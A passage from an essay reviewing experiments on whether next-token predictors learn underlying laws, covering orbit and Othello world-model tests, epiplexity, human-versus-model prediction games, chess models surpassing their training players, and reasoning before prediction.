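Planetary motion provides a clear test because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity predict the same paths in different ways. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The model's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999.

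According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict forces correctly. They fine-tuned their model on 1% of the true forces along orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to find the law behind its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), with no dependence on distance. The same search found Newton's law when the answers came from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

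The force in this test depends partly on the planet's own mass, which has very little effect on its path, so a model barely needs to represent that mass to predict orbits. This explains the model's failure less well in our own solar system, where the masses never change and the model had some true forces to learn from. It also doesn't explain why some of the formulas leave out distance.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, after which about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to output the board position, it often made mistakes. But the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the network had recovered enough of the position to predict the next token.

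In a further test, they gave each position a random label, fine-tuned networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether different games that led to the same position received the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without that training. Other researchers had read the board from the activations of Othello-playing networks. The findings are compatible because a network may contain information without using it when it learns something new. Similarly, the small transformers may not use the beliefs that linear regression found in them when they learn a new task.

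Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. The network received the bins as unrelated symbols and had to learn which were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues tried to read coordinates from the codes that the published model had learned for its bins, R² was 0.86, which they considered too imprecise for calculating distances. In their experiments on simple waves, doubling the number of bins took about 2.2 times as much data to keep the network's map of the bins equally accurate.

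They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with squared error as the penalty, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to handle small mistakes. This is no longer strictly next-token prediction. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given.

| Past positions visible | Ellipse parameters, R² | Forces, R² | Prediction error |
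|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | lower |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | higher |

With short time steps, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions can use this rule if it computes the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given a hundred can fit the whole ellipse and continue along it, which is less sensitive to noise. So the network with the more accurate forces made the worse predictions. If the aim had been only to predict orbits, training would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. This suggests that the imagined AI trained on Brahe's records of Mars would be more likely to learn ellipses than a law of gravity, although Liu and colleagues' data showed the orbits from above, not from a moving Earth.

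Liu and colleagues speculate that a model would need Newton's law to handle situations unlike any in its training data. If they are right, the loss on familiar orbits doesn't reward the model for knowledge that would help it elsewhere.

### Structure that the source does not contain

With the planets, a predictor could manage with less than the true law. In other cases, limits on computation force it to learn more than the source contains. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure this. Imagine sending somebody a large body of data in two parts: a program that assigns probabilities to the data, and the data encoded with those probabilities, which takes as many bits as the program's loss. Among all programs that finish within a time limit T, choose the program P that minimises

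length of P in bits + average total loss of P on the data.

The length of this best program is the data's *epiplexity* at the time limit T, which measures how much structure a predictor with that much time can usefully extract. The program's loss is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much that predictor still can't predict. Unlike V-entropy, which limits only the predictor, the practical version of the measure also counts training time.

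Under the definition, a piece of knowledge is worth including exactly when it saves more bits than it takes to describe and the program can still finish in time. For example, a description of some mechanism that takes 10,000 bits and saves a thousandth of a bit per token shortens the total once there are more than 10 million tokens. A random string has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since the best program gives even odds for every bit. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient predictors, the same is true of the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator.

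Nobody can search through all programs, so the paper estimates the two quantities by training networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the network is learning a lot of structure. A more rigorous method trains a student network on tokens sampled from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those tokens.

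They tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. For rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the networks quickly learned all the structure. For rule 30, the loss did not improve, because the result was effectively random to them. For rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the networks learned more structure. The three rules are about equally short to write down, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much a bounded predictor has to learn.

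Anyone with enough time can apply rule 54 step by step. A predictor without that time can learn the patterns the rule creates, such as gliders (small shapes that travel along the row), and what happens when two gliders collide. This takes a longer program but less computation. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that had to predict the final row directly with networks that could write out intermediate rows. The direct networks did better with little training computation. Above a certain amount of training computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because those networks had learned the short rule. The interpretation of these results rests on the losses and program lengths, since the researchers did not look inside the networks for gliders.

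In another experiment, they gave the networks a row of 32 cells with the first few hidden and trained them to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The lowest possible loss equals the number of hidden bits, and the networks approached it when few cells were hidden. But the training needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were trying every possible combination and discarding those that didn't match the output so far. A predictor can therefore recover a hidden cause by elimination when there are a few dozen possibilities.

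With an easier hidden cause, the trained network learned a method that the program writing the text never used. Each text listed the probabilities with which eight symbols follow one another, with some missing, and continued with 512 symbols drawn according to the full set. The program looked up every probability. The network used the ones it could see and estimated the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which so far, and it reached the loss that this combination allows. Epiplexity was higher when the network needed both methods than when either one was enough.

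Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on a large collection of chess games, using one of two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by simply tracking the pieces. The second gave the final position first, so the network had to predict the moves from it. The second format produced a higher loss and, with enough computation, a higher epiplexity. They then fine-tuned both kinds of network on new tasks. The two did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the networks trained on the second format were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

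This may have a simpler explanation than extra structure. Both new tasks begin with a position, and only the networks trained on the harder order had practised reading a position before predicting anything. A fairer test would use tasks whose format matched neither order. The evidence from natural data is also correlational. Web text had a higher estimated epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the lowest, with over 99% of their information being unpredictable detail. This ranking fits the observation that training on text transfers most widely. A method of selecting training text that had improved language models on other tasks also raised the estimate.

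The measure has weaknesses, several of which Finzi and colleagues point out. The rough estimate is usually several times larger than the rigorous one and lacks a proof that it bounds the true value. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers tuned the training. Epiplexity counts structure of every kind, so a high value doesn't mean that the structure will be useful for any particular task. The theory is also much weaker than the experiments suggest. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They conjecture that no fixed bound limits how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data.

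### Which causes are worth recovering

A bounded learner benefits from representing a hidden cause if the cause affects enough of the later text, the text so far contains evidence of it that the learner can use with its limited resources, and no simpler summary predicts about as well. Many hidden causes in ordinary writing meet these conditions. A document's language, its subject, the town where a story is set and the writer's education all affect thousands of tokens, and a few sentences are often enough to narrow them down. An illness affects the symptoms, test results and treatment in a report, so one representation of it can replace many separate shortcuts. When the evidence fits several possibilities, the learner predicts best by keeping a probability for each.

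The exact thought behind an invented word such as "mongo" probably fails all three conditions. The deepest cause can also be less useful for prediction than something more superficial. An ellipse summarises a long record of an orbit better than the force does, and gliders in a cellular automaton are more useful than the rule that creates them when the predictor lacks time to apply the rule.

Sutskever's claim therefore holds for bounded predictors in a limited form. Training rewards them for representing differences between possible causes when those differences affect later text, in as much detail as their capacity allows. A model can then predict familiar text very well and still fail when asked about a planet's mass or the full position on a board, because working those out would have done too little to improve its predictions during training.

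## Whether the prediction task stops rewarding skill at the human level

Researchers can test claim (b), that the prediction task does not stop rewarding skill at the human level, by having people and models predict the same text. They don't need to calculate the bounded optimum, because if a network of practical size has a lower loss than people do, the optimum for that size must also be below the human loss.

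### People and small models play the same game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two comparisons on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people were paid $30 an hour to go through passages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the right answer. They averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million weights, beat every participant.

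Part of the gap arose because the players had not studied how the tokeniser splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, about 62% of the tokens, the gap shrank considerably. But this also excluded many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate better than people do, so tokenisation may not be the only reason the gap shrank. Practice made little difference. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, over about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is a short time to learn an unfamiliar skill, and Shlegeris and colleagues thought some people might eventually beat the smaller models, though not ones that are much larger.

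Accuracy is not what training improves, so the second comparison estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can say how much likelier one token is than another, and ratios are enough. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and you consider "cat" twice as likely as "dog" and four times as likely as "fish". Your probability for "cat" must then be

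1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 57%.

In each round, players saw a passage and two tokens, the true next token and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They stated how likely each was to be the true one. GPT-2 mostly generates likely tokens, which make up most of the sum in the formula. Shlegeris and colleagues could therefore estimate the sum over the whole vocabulary from about ten generated tokens per passage, weighted according to how often GPT-2 generates them.

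The players did worse than GPT-2 small here as well, but this evidence is weaker. It rests on 1,640 answers about only 120 true tokens, and the calculation treats all 54 players as having the same probabilities. Players could choose only among eleven values from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that people may have scored badly partly because they are poor at stating calibrated probabilities. However, a small number of proposals makes any predictor's perplexity look too low, and this error favours the players.

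A 2020 presentation had put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people the better predictors. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people had rated how human some sentences sounded. The researchers who ran that study had fitted a curve to the ratings of much weaker models and extended it far beyond them. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues tested people and GPT-2 directly on the transcript of a podcast. The 50 people together got 28% of the words right and GPT-2 got 36%, which agrees with the guessing game.

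More recent studies with people have mostly had other aims. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) repeats Shannon's guessing experiment in Ukrainian to estimate the language's entropy, and describes modern language models as significantly better than humans at the task. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' predictions with the words people supply to complete a sentence, and notes that large models diverge from people's preferences.

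Reading times show the same divergence. People read predictable words faster, so a model's probabilities can be compared with how long readers spend on each word. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that mainstream language models have become less and less useful for studying human prediction. They find that as models got better at predicting the next word, their probabilities at first matched human data more closely, then less closely. They point to the models' memory, which far exceeds that of humans, as an explanation. Training therefore kept rewarding better prediction after models had stopped becoming more like human predictors, which the imitation argument would not lead us to expect.

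A model that already predicted text better than every human player could still lower its loss a great deal, as the slope defence of Yudkowsky's essay requires. On unseen passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of 29.3 and GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, had 12.5, a difference of about 1.2 bits per token. The margins of error are wide, but the difference was about the same on passages from the training data.

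### Prediction and general ability are different scales

GPT-Neo-125M is a poor writer. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones. A predictor also has to use some of its capacity on details that no reader would notice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

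A model that understands nothing of a text can still have a lower average loss than a person who understands it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model saves half a bit on each of 99 tokens out of 100 because it has learned how often words and punctuation marks follow one another. The person saves nothing on those tokens but saves 10 bits on the hundredth by following the argument. The model saves 49.5 bits in total and the person 10, so the model's average loss is about 0.4 bits per token lower.

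Models passed the human score on the loss scale when they were still far worse than people at most other things, so that score is not a threshold for human-level intelligence. The measurements establish (b) for prediction as a whole, but they don't show that training still rewards better medical or scientific reasoning once a model reasons as well as a doctor or a scientist. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on this narrower claim, and average scores on web pages can't test it because such reasoning affects so few tokens.

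The results are mixed for claim (c), that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Being human isn't enough to match even a small model at next-token prediction, so Yudkowsky's modest reading holds at a standard that real systems reach, not only at perfection. But the same small model can't do what people do, which supports Kulveit's objection that the two tasks have no common measure of difficulty. Because the players read random web pages, the results don't test his guess that a person who had studied one writer closely would predict that writer's text better than GPT-4 would.

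### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also tested the imitation argument in chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess website, without giving them the board or the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

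The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program that picks the moves favours probable ones. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves with the probabilities the network gives them, while near zero it almost always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The third network did not surpass the players it was trained on.

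The explanation is a majority vote. Suppose ten players each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes. An ideal predictor of their games gives the best move a probability of 60%. Drawing moves with the predicted probabilities produces a player who is right 60% of the time, no better than the ten, but always choosing the most probable move produces the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the first method can never beat the best of the players it learned from, provided that every position is equally likely to come from any of them, because the predictor's play is then an average of theirs.

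Much of the gain came from a few positions. In the weakest network's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably those where a weak player is likely to blunder. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

A vote works only if the voters make different mistakes. If six players in ten fall for the same trap, the most probable move is the one that falls into it. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that this is why the third network did not improve on its teachers. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but random errors alone do not explain the difference between a player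 rated 1500 and one rated 2000.

These results refute the simplest version of the imitation argument, that a system trained only to predict people can't outperform them. They also fit Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress, since the network can play better than it does at a temperature of 1, where it reproduces players' mistakes. But they don't support (b), because the training loss doesn't reward the stronger play. A predictor that put nearly all its probability on the best move would have a very high loss whenever a real player blundered. The improvement came from a change the researchers made to the output after training.

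Averaging out errors also can't produce an idea that none of the teachers had. A vote among astronomers who all expect circular orbits will not produce an ellipse. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of novel abstract reasoning, or of solutions that a human expert could not devise. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes denoising from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation. In experiments on all three, using simulated experts who each had their own expertise, several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model to surpass its sources.

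### Reasoning before each token

Yudkowsky's argument about time assumes that the model makes one pass per token. Developers can relax this limit by letting the model write out some reasoning before it predicts. It would take experiments to find out how much this lowers the bounded optimum on real text.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, started from a 14-billion-weight model that could already reason in writing. They gave it unfinished solutions to competition mathematics problems. At each chosen position, the model wrote eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what came next. A correct guess earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and training made the successful chains more likely. They then measured accuracy on 200 unseen examples, leaving out the most predictable tokens:

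| Method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, original model | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Reasoning first, original model | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| Reasoning first, after training | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

When a model hadn't been trained for this task, reasoning first made its predictions far worse. In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in a smaller model, whose accuracy on easy tokens fell from 47% to 11% when it reasoned first. Both models had extra computation available but hadn't learned to use it.

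After training, the gain over direct prediction was three to four percentage points, enough to match a model more than twice the size. This took much more computation, since the model could generate up to 8,192 tokens before predicting one. An example from Dong and colleagues suggests why the gain was not larger. A text on vectors reaches the words "we can go over some", and the model generates "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates. All three fit, and no amount of reasoning can show which one the writer chose.

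Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a lower loss. With a reward of 1 or 0, the best strategy is always to name the single most probable token, whereas the training loss requires good probabilities for all of them. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that matches the loss:

reward = log P(next token | text, reasoning) − log P(next token | text).

A chain of reasoning that raises the probability of the true token from 25% to 50% earns a reward of 1 bit. The starting probability, 25% here, comes from a slightly older, averaged version of the model that doesn't reason first. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss relative to that version. Their main results, however, are scores on mathematics and science tests, which don't measure how far the loss fell. The average score of a model with 1.7 billion weights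 rose from 30% to 36%, compared with 31% after ordinary training on the same text.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, checked how much of the improvement in prediction comes from the reasoning. They tracked a model's accuracy on 2,048 tokens it was uncertain about as it went through the kind of training Dong and colleagues used. Its accuracy with reasoning rose from 29% to 55%. Without reasoning, it got about 48% of the same tokens right throughout, so the benefit of reasoning at the end was about seven points. By then the reasoning had shrunk to a few short templates that completed the nearby phrase. When they instead mixed the same solutions into ordinary training, the model ended up better at mathematics after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and this training used less than a sixtieth of the computation.

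*LoopRPT* replaces written reasoning with loops: the network passes its internal values through the same layers up to four times before predicting. Training raised the accuracy of a 2.6-billion-weight network that could stop early from 34.4% to 37.2% on hard tokens, while the average number of loops fell from 3.5 to 2.3. The network became more accurate with less computation, so the original must have been short of the best accuracy possible within its computational limit, and training could improve it without raising that limit.

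The experiments with written reasoning found gains of about three to seven points of accuracy on difficult tokens in mathematical text. Better training might produce larger gains, so these figures aren't an upper limit on how much written reasoning could improve the best bounded predictor. The gain must also depend heavily on the text. With enough written steps, a predictor would be able to compute the answer on the page with a string hashed a million times, instead of guessing it. In a story or a news report, much of the remaining loss may come from choices that the earlier text doesn't determine.

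### Reinforcement learning and tools

Developers of the strongest systems of 2026 add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and many of these systems can search the web or run code. The reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how well any person wrote, so the imitation argument never applied to that stage. Outperforming human experts therefore doesn't by itself confirm an argument about next-token prediction when such a system does it. If the system factors a number by running a program, its success is even weaker evidence of what its network learned from text.

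Later training doesn't account for all of a model's ability either. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens of the answer and stayed close after that. When the researchers gave the original model the opening that reinforcement learning favours and let it continue, it recovered most of the gain in accuracy. In those runs, most of the ability was already present after text prediction, and reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to start in a way that used it. But the finding covers only particular models and mathematics problems, and it doesn't show that text prediction alone had made the models more skilled than the people who wrote the text.
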